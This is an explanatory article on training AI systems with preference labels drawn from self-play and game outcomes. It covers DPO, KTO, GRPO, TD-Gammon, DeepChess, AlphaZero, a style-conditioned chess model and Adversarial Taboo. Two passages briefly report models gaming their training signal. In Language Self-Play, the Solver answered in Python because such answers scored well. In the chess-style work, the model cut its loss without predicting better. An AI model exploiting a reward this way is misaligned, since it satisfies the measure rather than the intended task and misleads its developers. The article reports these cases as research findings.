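# Training AI systems on preference data generated by self-play and games

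## How a game result becomes a preference label

In self-play, a program plays a game against itself, or against earlier copies of itself, and learns from the results. Self-play has long been used in board games, where the best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained entirely on its own games. Preference training comes from more recent work on language models. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one.

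The two methods fit together because finished games also allow a comparison. If one way of playing won and another lost, the result ranks them without a human judge. Researchers have used such rankings to train systems on games including backgammon, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and lying. Those who train language models this way often hope for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or games not included in the training.

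### The cost of human comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. Second, the model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, human labellers mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and developers use these labels to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. Third, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

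*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls preference data relatively scarce and expensive to collect, and *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes human comparisons as potentially very costly. Even so, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models kept the pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar quality, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

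### What a game supplies

In a game, the labeller is replaced by an outcome rule, which is a program that takes a finished game and returns a win, a loss, a draw or a score. The rule needs almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same game.

The player in such a game is a policy, a rule that gives each possible move a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the model's next response as the move. In self-play, the policy plays against itself or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. Many of the games in this field are zero-sum, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. When two copies of a policy play a zero-sum game to a decisive result, the game yields one example of winning play and one of losing play.

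A trajectory is the full record of one game, including every situation, every move and the result. Preference training usually needs a smaller unit, the preference pair, which is two responses to the same situation with one marked better. Converting trajectories into pairs is difficult because the outcome rule scores whole games, but training has to change single moves. Working out which moves deserve credit or blame for the result is called credit assignment.

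Marking all of the winner's moves as good and all of the loser's as bad can mislabel individual moves. Suppose Anna and Ben play a version of Nim with five stones, in which players take turns removing one or two stones and whoever takes the last one wins. Anna moves first, both players take one stone every turn, and Anna wins. Her opening move is a mistake because it leaves four stones. Ben correctly takes one to leave three, a position from which the player to move loses against perfect play. On his next turn, Ben makes the mistake of taking only one of the two remaining stones, which lets Anna take the last. A trainer who labels moves by the result will reward Anna's bad opening and punish Ben's correct reply.

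### Nim with five stones

One remedy is to try each move from the same position and play out the rest of the game. Suppose the game starts with five stones and, after the opening move, both players choose at random, with equal chances of taking one stone or two whenever both are possible.

Let $W(n)$ be the probability that the player about to move wins when $n$ stones remain. With no stones left the opponent has just taken the last one, so $W(0)=0$. With one stone left the player takes it and wins, so $W(1)=1$. In every larger position the player leaves either $n-1$ or $n-2$ stones with equal chance, and wins whenever the opponent, who is now the one to move, does not:

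$$W(n)=\tfrac12\bigl(1-W(n-1)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-W(n-2)\bigr)$$

Working upwards gives

$$W(2)=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(1)=\tfrac12,\qquad W(3)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac14,\qquad W(4)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac58$$

If a player opens by taking two stones, three remain and the opponent wins 25% of the time, so taking two wins 75% of games. If the player opens by taking one, four remain and the opponent wins 62.5% of the time, so taking one wins 37.5%.

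A trainer sees only results, not these figures. Suppose the trainer plays one trial game with each opening and forms a pair if exactly one of them wins.

| Taking two | Taking one | Probability | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| wins | loses | 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.469 | correct pair |
| loses | wins | 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094 | reversed pair |
| wins | wins | 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.281 | none |
| loses | loses | 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156 | none |

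The last two rows add up to 0.4375, so nearly half of the trials produce no preference. The preference is correct in 0.469 of all trials, which is about 83% of the 0.5625 that produce one. The outcome rule scored every game correctly, so the errors come from using the result of a whole game to judge its opening move. A trainer can reduce these errors by playing many games with each move and comparing win rates.

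The labels also depend on who plays the rest of the game. If both players were perfect after the opening, taking two would always win, taking one would always lose, and every pair would be correct. Random play can produce a preference between moves that are equally good under perfect play. With three stones on the table, both moves lose against a perfect opponent, but against a random opponent, taking one stone wins half the time and taking two never wins. A label that favours taking one is correct against the random opponent but carries no information about better opponents. Similarly, a policy that has learned only what beats its usual partners may have high exploitability, which is the amount it loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

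### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning wins and losses into something a training algorithm can use takes a model of how comparisons come out. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\lambda_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \lambda_i=e^{r_i}$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores $r_i$ and $r_j$. In a reward model, $r$ is the predicted reward of an answer, and training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess, in their common logistic form, use the same curve on another scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

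The five-stone example fits this formula exactly if we count only decisive pairs. If a move's strength is its odds of winning, taking two has strength 0.75/0.25 = 3 and taking one has strength 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. The formula then predicts that taking two wins 3/(3 + 0.6) of decisive pairs, which matches the 83% found above and corresponds to an advantage of about 280 Elo points.

The model cannot represent ties, so developers tend to drop them. It also ranks all items on a single scale, so it cannot represent a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Self-Play Probabilistic Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological evidence that human preferences sometimes contain such loops. Games can contain them too, as rock-paper-scissors does.

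### Labels as pairs: DPO

The older procedure fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its starting point is the usual goal of high reward with a penalty for drift, where a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r(x,y)$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form: it is the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each response reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and the total scaled back to one. Solving this for the reward gives

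$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The scaling term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and its starting point. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive for a response that training has made more probable and negative for one that it has made less so. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

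$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the data. Each training step pushes the probability of the winner up and that of the loser down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. One caution applies. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the winner's own probability stands still or drops. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work that found this.

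The formula applies equally to a pair from two Nim trials and a pair from a human labeller, because it doesn't require a human to have chosen $y_w$.

How much harm do the reversed pairs do? Chen and colleagues give the ideal result of DPO when a label is right only with probability $\gamma$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

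For the Nim pairs, $\gamma$ is 5/6 and the fraction in brackets equals 5. A policy that initially chose the two openings equally often would, after training, choose the better one five times as often as the other at $\beta=1$, and nearly ten million times as often at $\beta=0.1$, a value the same researchers used on summarization data. With enough pairs, the policy can therefore find the right move even if one label in six is wrong. With only a few pairs it might not, since the first three labels could all be wrong.

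Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the ideal DPO policy can still favour the response that loses most comparisons, if the starting policy favours it strongly enough. In the Nim case, the starting policy would have to favour taking one by more than five to one at $\beta=1$, or by almost ten million to one at $\beta=0.1$. The risk is greater when the labels are close to even and the penalty on drift is strong.

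If a trainer kept the undecided trials and picked each winner by coin toss, $\gamma$ would fall from 0.83 to about 0.69, and the factor of 5 would shrink to 2.2. Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in experiments on translation and summarization, where near-ties with a nominal winner made ordinary DPO perform worse and kept the model closer to its starting point. When they replaced Bradley-Terry with two older models that give ties a separate probability, the loss of performance disappeared. One of these, Davidson's model, fits the Nim trials rather well. With the researchers' setting for how often equally strong options tie, and a strength ratio of five to one, it predicts that 0.477 of pairs will be correct, 0.095 reversed and 0.427 tied.

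### Labels as single marks: KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does away with pairs. It trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl(\lambda_y-v(x,y)\bigr),\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(h_\theta(y)-z_0)\bigr)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-h_\theta(y))\bigr)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

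As in the DPO loss, $h_\theta(y)$ measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the whole policy has moved from its starting point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, which are unrelated to the Bradley-Terry strengths, set how much good and bad examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. The loss decreases when $h_\theta(y)$ rises relative to $z_0$ for good responses or drops relative to $z_0$ for bad ones.

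KTO is attractive for game data because every decisive game yields a mark. If both Nim openings win their trial, a pairwise method has no preference to learn from, while KTO receives two good marks. KTO also tolerates lopsided data, which matters for a weak player that loses most of its games. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set, even with up to 90% of the desirable examples removed from KTO's data and $\lambda_D$ raised to compensate. Across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one comparison, switching from DPO to KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%.

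KTO is also partly protected against wrong labels. If an example disagrees very strongly with the current policy, its effect on the parameters shrinks towards zero, so the method tends to ignore a good move that was labelled bad because the game was lost. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

A bare mark loses some information. In a position where almost any move wins, both the better and the worse move will get mostly good marks. The reference point does not correct for this because it measures how far the policy has drifted, not how difficult the position is.

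### Labels as scores against a baseline: policy gradients and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn from a numerical score. The policy plays a game, the outcome rule scores it, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that the moves in a high-scoring game become slightly more probable. A single update is often wrong, as with Anna's opening, but the mistakes tend to average out over many games. Taking one stone loses 62.5% of the games in which it is played, so the algorithm penalizes it more often than it rewards it.

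Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score from a position, makes the training steps less noisy. In five-stone Nim, a player who opens at random wins 56.25% of games, so the baseline is 0.5625. On average, taking two stones scores 0.1875 above the baseline and taking one scores 0.1875 below it. With the baseline subtracted, a win from a position that players nearly always win from counts for little. Single marks lack this correction.

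Estimating the baseline can be expensive. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

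Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a policy plays four games from the same position, winning three and losing one. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each win receives +0.58 and the loss receives −1.73. If the policy wins all four, the rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal.

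In the original work, a trained reward model supplied the rewards. Later researchers have often replaced it with a program. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a rule-based verifier to check answers to mathematical problems. A game's outcome rule can also supply the rewards.

The three forms of label are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers the smallest case, a group of two attempts in which one succeeds and one fails. The scores are +1 and −1, and the update amounts to a DPO-style contrast between the two attempts. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) generalizes this to larger groups. With $m$ wins and $n$ losses among $K$ attempts, the GRPO update equals $\sqrt{mn}/K$ times the difference between the average winning direction and the average losing direction. This is a positively weighted average of the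 differences between each win and each loss, and DPO builds its update from the same pairwise differences. The proof assumes two-valued rewards, whole-trajectory updates and no clipping (which limits the size of each step), so it describes an idealized version of the algorithm.

Undecided trials become a problem again when groups are small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends groups of two mainly for tasks that the model solves 30 to 70% of the time, because at success rates below about 10% most groups consist of two failures. The win rate in five-stone Nim with random play is within that range, and about half the groups of two would contain one win and one loss.

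None of this determines how much credit each move in a game deserves. Basic GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same score, so a brilliant move and a blunder in the same won game receive equal credit. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each reasoning step, but that version needs another trained model to judge the steps, and the rule that decides a game's result doesn't judge individual steps.

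The same work expresses the methods in a single formula. Each method changes the log-probability of the tokens in its data, and the methods differ in the multiplier they apply. Behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to imitate recorded moves, often only those of winners, always uses a multiplier of 1. It copies whatever is in the record and learns nothing from losses if the record contains only wins. Results also depend on where the data comes from. In a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, imitating the current policy's correct answers worked about as well early in training as imitating the initial model's, and clearly better later. The test used mathematics, but the reason for the result also applies to games. As a policy improves, its old games become the record of a different and weaker player.

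### Other methods called self-play

Several well-known methods for language models use the word "self-play" but take their labels from somewhere other than the rules of a game.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), in which the model answers a prompt for which the training data already contain a reference answer. The reference answer is always labelled the winner and the model's answer the loser. The updated model then writes new losing answers for the next round. Alami and colleagues describe the procedure as repeated DPO on such pairs. The "game" is to tell the two sources apart, and nobody checks whether the reference answer is better. The method reaches its optimum when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, so the quality of the reference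 answers limits how much the model can improve. The paper describes these answers as human, but the dialogues in its main experiment came from a collection produced with OpenAI's models. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

Self-Play Probabilistic Preference Optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, is closer to a real game. Two responses to the same prompt compete, and each player tries to maximize the chance that its response is preferred. The algorithm looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. It can handle preference loops because it uses the probability of winning each comparison instead of a single score per response. However, PairRM, a learned preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, judges the comparisons, so any bias in it affects which responses count as winners.

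*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has one model play two roles, a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that carries them out. A separate reward model scores the Solver's answers. In the basic version, the Challenger scores higher when the Solver does badly, which makes the game zero-sum. In some runs, play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver began answering most instructions in Python, even when code was not useful, because such answers scored well. The researchers therefore added a second score of up to seven points, which a frozen copy of the original model gives for the quality of the exchange. Both roles receive this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and part of the label is now the model's self-assessment. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original 3-billion-parameter model, where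 an even match would give each side a third of the wins and leave a third tied. Ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%.

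## Backgammon, chess and Go: the first training labels taken from game results

Neural networks for backgammon, a two-player dice game, first learned from a human expert's scores. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1987), in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on a large set of positions scored by an expert, and it reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. Game results replaced the expert only gradually, and the kind of judgement the expert supplied changed first.

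### The expert's moves as preferences

Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, replaced experts' move scores with comparisons between moves. Scoring every legal move takes an expert a very long time, and the expert can't skip the bad ones, because a network that has never seen bad moves tends to rate everything highly. Experts also seldom think in absolute scores, so it is easier to record the moves they play. If an expert picks one of 20 legal moves, the record yields 19 preference pairs, with the chosen move preferred in each.

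The network takes two positions, $a$ and $b$, that different moves would lead to, and its output indicates which is better. Nothing in an ordinary network prevents its rankings from forming a loop. Tesauro ruled this out by building the network from two halves with matching weights. Each half reduces one position to a single number $s$, and the output depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \succ b)=\sigma\bigl(s(a)-s(b)\bigr)$$

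With a logistic output unit, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, and $s$ does the job of the reward $r$.

The data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest group of test positions, the comparison network chose his move 65% of the time, against 58% for an older network trained on scores. The comparison network had about 300 weights, and the older one had 8,000. The full system won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, up from 59% of 500. It also won 42% of 400 games against Tesauro, up from 35% of 100, though that difference could be due to chance.

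### TD-Gammon: results in place of the expert

A network that copies an expert also copies the expert's mistakes. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, points out that backgammon players had abandoned many firmly held beliefs over the previous 20 years. His program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself instead of imitating experts. Its network started with random weights, and the only training label was the result of each game.

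The network estimates the chances of four results, a normal win or a double win for each side. To choose a move, it scores every position it can reach and picks the best. The training method, temporal-difference learning, works as follows:

1. After each move, the network estimates the result of the game from the new position.
2. The algorithm changes the weights so that the previous estimate moves a little closer to the new one.
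3. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

Let $Y_t$ be an estimate at step $t$ and $w_t$ the weights. The update is

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which the weights must change to raise estimate $k$. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each correction reaches. At $\lambda=0$ it affects only the latest estimate, and at $\lambda=1$ it affects all earlier ones at full strength.

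This addresses the credit-assignment problem. In the Nim game where Anna and Ben remove one stone each turn, Anna wins despite a bad opening. Suppose a program keeps a table of Anna's chances, with every entry starting at 0.5, and uses $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$. During the first game, successive estimates are equal, so nothing changes until the end. The win then raises the entry for the last position, in which Anna faces a single stone, from 0.5 to 0.55. If the players repeat the game, the entry before it rises to 0.505. The opening gets no credit from the first win because credit moves back only one position per game. If both players choose at random over many games, the entries settle near the win rates calculated earlier.

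At the start of training, TD-Gammon's games often lasted several hundred or several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play. The program learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

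The versions that challenged top players used some human knowledge. Tesauro gave them the hand-designed features he had built for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games, though 40 games is a small sample in a game with dice. Robertie thought a few of the program's strategies were better than the ones top players usually used. He also found small errors in its use of the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. Self-play had not included the cube, and Tesauro added a separate formula for it after training.

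### DeepChess: pairs from won and lost games

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) combined Tesauro's two ideas, comparing positions and learning from results, in a chess program. It trained a network on pairs of positions, one from a game that White won and one from a game that Black won, and labeled the position from White's win as better for White. Many of these labels are wrong, just as Anna's win in Nim would mislabel her opening, but the method only requires that positions from won games be better on average.

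These aren't preference pairs in the strict sense, because the two positions come from unrelated games and no player had to choose between them. DeepChess took its 640,000 games from CCRL, a project that rates chess programs by playing them against one another, so it isn't an example of self-play either. White won 221,695 of the games and Black won 164,387. David and colleagues dropped the draws, about 40% of the total, after finding that including them did not help.

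They took ten positions at random from each decisive game, leaving out the first five moves and any position in which the next move was a capture. Captures were excluded because they often produce an advantage that lasts only until the opponent recaptures. The resulting 3.86 million positions can form about 6.5 trillion pairs, but all the labels come from 386,082 game results.

The network picked the position from White's win in 98.0% of validation pairs. That figure may be too high. David and colleagues describe setting aside individual positions for validation, not whole games, so the network may have trained on other positions from the same games.

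The matches against other programs are better evidence. The researchers took Falcon, a grandmaster-level program that its developers had tuned by hand for nearly ten years, and replaced its evaluation function with DeepChess. Because DeepChess compares positions without scoring them, they also rewrote Falcon's search to keep the best positions found so far instead of their scores. Over 100 games, the modified program beat the original Falcon by 51.5 to 48.5, effectively a tie. DeepChess took four times as long to evaluate a position, and with four times as much thinking time it won by 63.5 to 36.5, a difference of 96 Elo points. It also beat Crafty, another well-known program, by 59 to 41.

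DeepChess's upper layers mix information from both positions. Unlike Tesauro's comparison network, it could therefore in principle rank position A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: search as a second source of labels

DeepChess learned from games that other programs had played, so it needed strong programs to exist already. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave as the reason that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

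Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop in its general form, AlphaZero, which also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi. A single network takes a position and produces two outputs, a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

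1. From the current position, the program runs a tree search, which explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to high estimates and that it has explored little so far.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move and converts the counts into new probabilities $\pi$. It plays a move according to $\pi$, and the same program then moves for the other side.
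3. When the game ends, the outcome rule returns $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game receives this label, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that $v$ moves towards $z$ and $p$ towards $\pi$.

The loss for one position combines both targets:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

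The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose the network gives both openings in five-stone Nim a probability of 0.5, and a search of 100 continuations starts by taking two stones in 80 and one stone in 20. The label is then 0.8 for taking two and 0.2 for taking one, whichever move the program plays and whoever wins. A lucky win therefore doesn't directly reward a bad opening. The result affects only $v$, where errors tend to average out because the network trains on similar positions from many games. Better estimates improve the search, which then produces better move labels.

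AlphaGo Zero also used game results to choose which network generated its self-play games. After each round of training, a new network had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one to replace it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network.

AlphaGo Zero beat the previously published version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to 0, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each of its three games, with one minute per move:

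| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess result also refuted a 2016 prediction by David and colleagues that this type of search would not work in chess, where a single overlooked reply can ruin a position. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to the more promising ones.

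Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so they did not test whether skill in one game transfers to another. Later researchers found that weak opponents could beat superhuman Go programs, so beating the strongest available program does not show that a player has no weaknesses.

### What a language model lacks

A board-game program has exact rules that determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the final result. A language model has similar rules when it plays a word game, but no rule determines whether its answer to an open question is good.

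A language model also has far more options than a game program. Tesauro puts the typical number of legal moves at about 20 for each roll in backgammon and 30 to 40 in chess, and a Go board has 361 points. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a single reply may contain hundreds of tokens. It therefore can't score every possible reply before choosing one, the way TD-Gammon could score every possible move.

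Simulating a board game also takes little computation. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in roughly nine hours, though it needed 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate them. A language model has to run a much larger network for every token, and if it will interact with people, the simulation also needs a believable substitute for a person.

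Search may be the most important difference, because it produces labels that are better than the policy's own choices. The DPO and GRPO procedures described earlier don't use search. They rank responses from existing data or from the policy itself, so if every response is poor, the label can only identify the least poor one. But deep search isn't always essential. Backgammon has too many combinations of dice rolls and moves to search deeply, several hundred per turn, yet TD-Gammon became strong with little or no lookahead. It relied on accurate estimates of each position's value, which are hard to obtain for an unfinished conversation.

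### CHSM8: preferences about style

Game results measure only how well a player plays, so they don't help someone who wants a chess opponent that attacks recklessly or exchanges queens early. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) introduces a model that accepts such requests as a written description of a playing style. The model is a 210-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it chooses moves without search.

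CHSM8 first learned to predict moves from 1.07 billion human games. Badanin then prepared 30 million examples, each pairing one player's side of a game with five descriptions of how that player played. Language models wrote the descriptions from the moves and from measured features such as captures and castling, without seeing the result. Badanin then used supervised fine-tuning to train CHSM8 to predict a player's moves from the description.

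In the DPO stage, both halves of a pair contain the same moves from the same human game. The chosen half includes a description of that game, and the rejected half includes a description of a different one. The label indicates only that the moves fit one description better than the other, and doesn't depend on self-play or game results.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which two responses share a prompt. The scaling term $Z(x)$ therefore no longer cancels, and the theory behind DPO doesn't directly apply. Early runs also showed that the model could lower its loss by making the moves very improbable under the wrong description, without predicting them any better under the right one. Its predictions under the right description got worse, and its strength fell by 50 to 145 Elo points. To counter this, Badanin added two terms to the loss, one that rewards accurate prediction under the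 right description and one that penalizes drift from the supervised model.

The final model trained for 20 minutes on about 560,000 examples. It and the supervised model each played 2,000 games per prompt against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal 2000 Elo:

| Prompt | Behaviour measured | Supervised, no prompt | Supervised, with prompt | DPO, with prompt | Elo with prompt, supervised / DPO |
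|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens early | Games with queens exchanged by each side's 20th move | 21% | 53% | 66% | 1827 / 1784 |
| Push pawns aggressively | Pawn moves as a share of all moves | 25.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% | 1819 / 1742 |
| Castle queenside and attack with pawns | Games with queenside castling | 13% | 89% | 94% | 1761 / 1717 |
| Attack the king at all costs | Checks per move | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 1752 / 1647 |

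Supervised training produced most of the change in queen exchanges and castling, and DPO added 13 and 5 percentage points, respectively. For pawn moves, DPO added 2.9 points to a supervised gain of 3.9. DPO didn't increase the number of checks under the attacking prompt.

Without a prompt, DPO did not measurably weaken play. The two models scored 1797 and 1792, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the rating by about 45 points compared with the original model. When the models followed a prompt, the DPO model was weaker than the supervised model in all four cases, by 43 to 105 points. Under the attacking prompt, the DPO model played 150 points below its normal level, while the supervised model lost 40.

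Badanin attributes that loss to the model following the instruction, since a model without search that gives up pieces for an attack will usually lose to an accurate engine. He concedes that the measure can't distinguish faithful attacking from bad play, and the number of checks, which didn't change, doesn't settle the question. Some of the gain in style may also be luck, because he selected the model from about 70 noisy runs. More training did not help. A model trained on all 27 million examples got better at telling right descriptions from wrong ones, but it exchanged queens early in only 58.7% of games when prompted to do so.

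## Adversarial Taboo: training a language model on the games it wins

Most conversations lack the exact rules that make self-play work in board games, and *SPADE* (2026) lists sparse rewards as a further difficulty for language models. Adversarial Taboo, a conversation game that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids part of this problem because a short program can determine who won, even though the players can say almost anything.

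In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two open language models on the game using a method they called SPAG (Self-Play of Adversarial Game). They mainly wanted to know whether practice at Taboo would improve scores on ordinary reasoning tests. Scores rose, but self-play accounts for less than half of the increase, and it is unclear whether competition between the players contributed.

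### The rules and the text check

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker and a defender hold a conversation. Only the attacker knows the target word, and it tries to make the defender say the word without realizing. The attacker can bring up anything related to the word but can't say it. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce one guess, in the form "I know the word! It is …". The defender wins if the guess is correct and loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won by the last turn, the game is a tie. In ordinary Taboo, including the version in *Playpen* (2025), the two players win together when the guesser finds the word.

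A program determines the outcome by checking the text. For each target word, it lists the plural and the forms with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". An attacker who uses any of these forms has broken the rules, and a defender who uses one in ordinary conversation loses. If the defender guesses instead, the program compares the guess with the target.

This check takes little compute and is consistent, but it doesn't measure knowledge directly. In one sample game, the target was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender correctly answered that it was momentum. The defender lost because it didn't recognize the question as a trap, though it would have won by phrasing the same answer as a guess. In another game, the target was "vaccine" and the defender said "vaccination". The game continued, presumably because the program's list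 didn't include that noun, and the defender guessed the word on its next turn.

### From GPT-4's games to self-play

One language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. If $\mu$ is the attacker's policy, $\nu$ the defender's, and $R(\tau)$ the attacker's total reward for a trajectory $\tau$, the aim of the game is

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)]$$

$R$ is 1 if the attacker wins, −1 if the defender wins and 0 for a tie. The attacker tries to raise $R$ and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

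Cheng and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and Baichuan-2-13B, which has 13 billion. Training went as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 played against itself, with one game for each of the 30,000 most common words on a list of English vocabulary. The limit on turns varied from three to eight.
2. Each open model learned to imitate the winner's turns in these games. Without this stage, the models could not reliably follow the rules.
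3. The model then played a copy of itself, with one game for each word on the full list of 50,000. These games lasted at most five turns. The prompts came in eight different wordings, so that the model would not become dependent on one.
4. The outcome rule sorted the games into attacker wins and defender wins, and training made the winner's turns more probable. Ordinary instruction data went into the same training, to preserve the model's general language ability.
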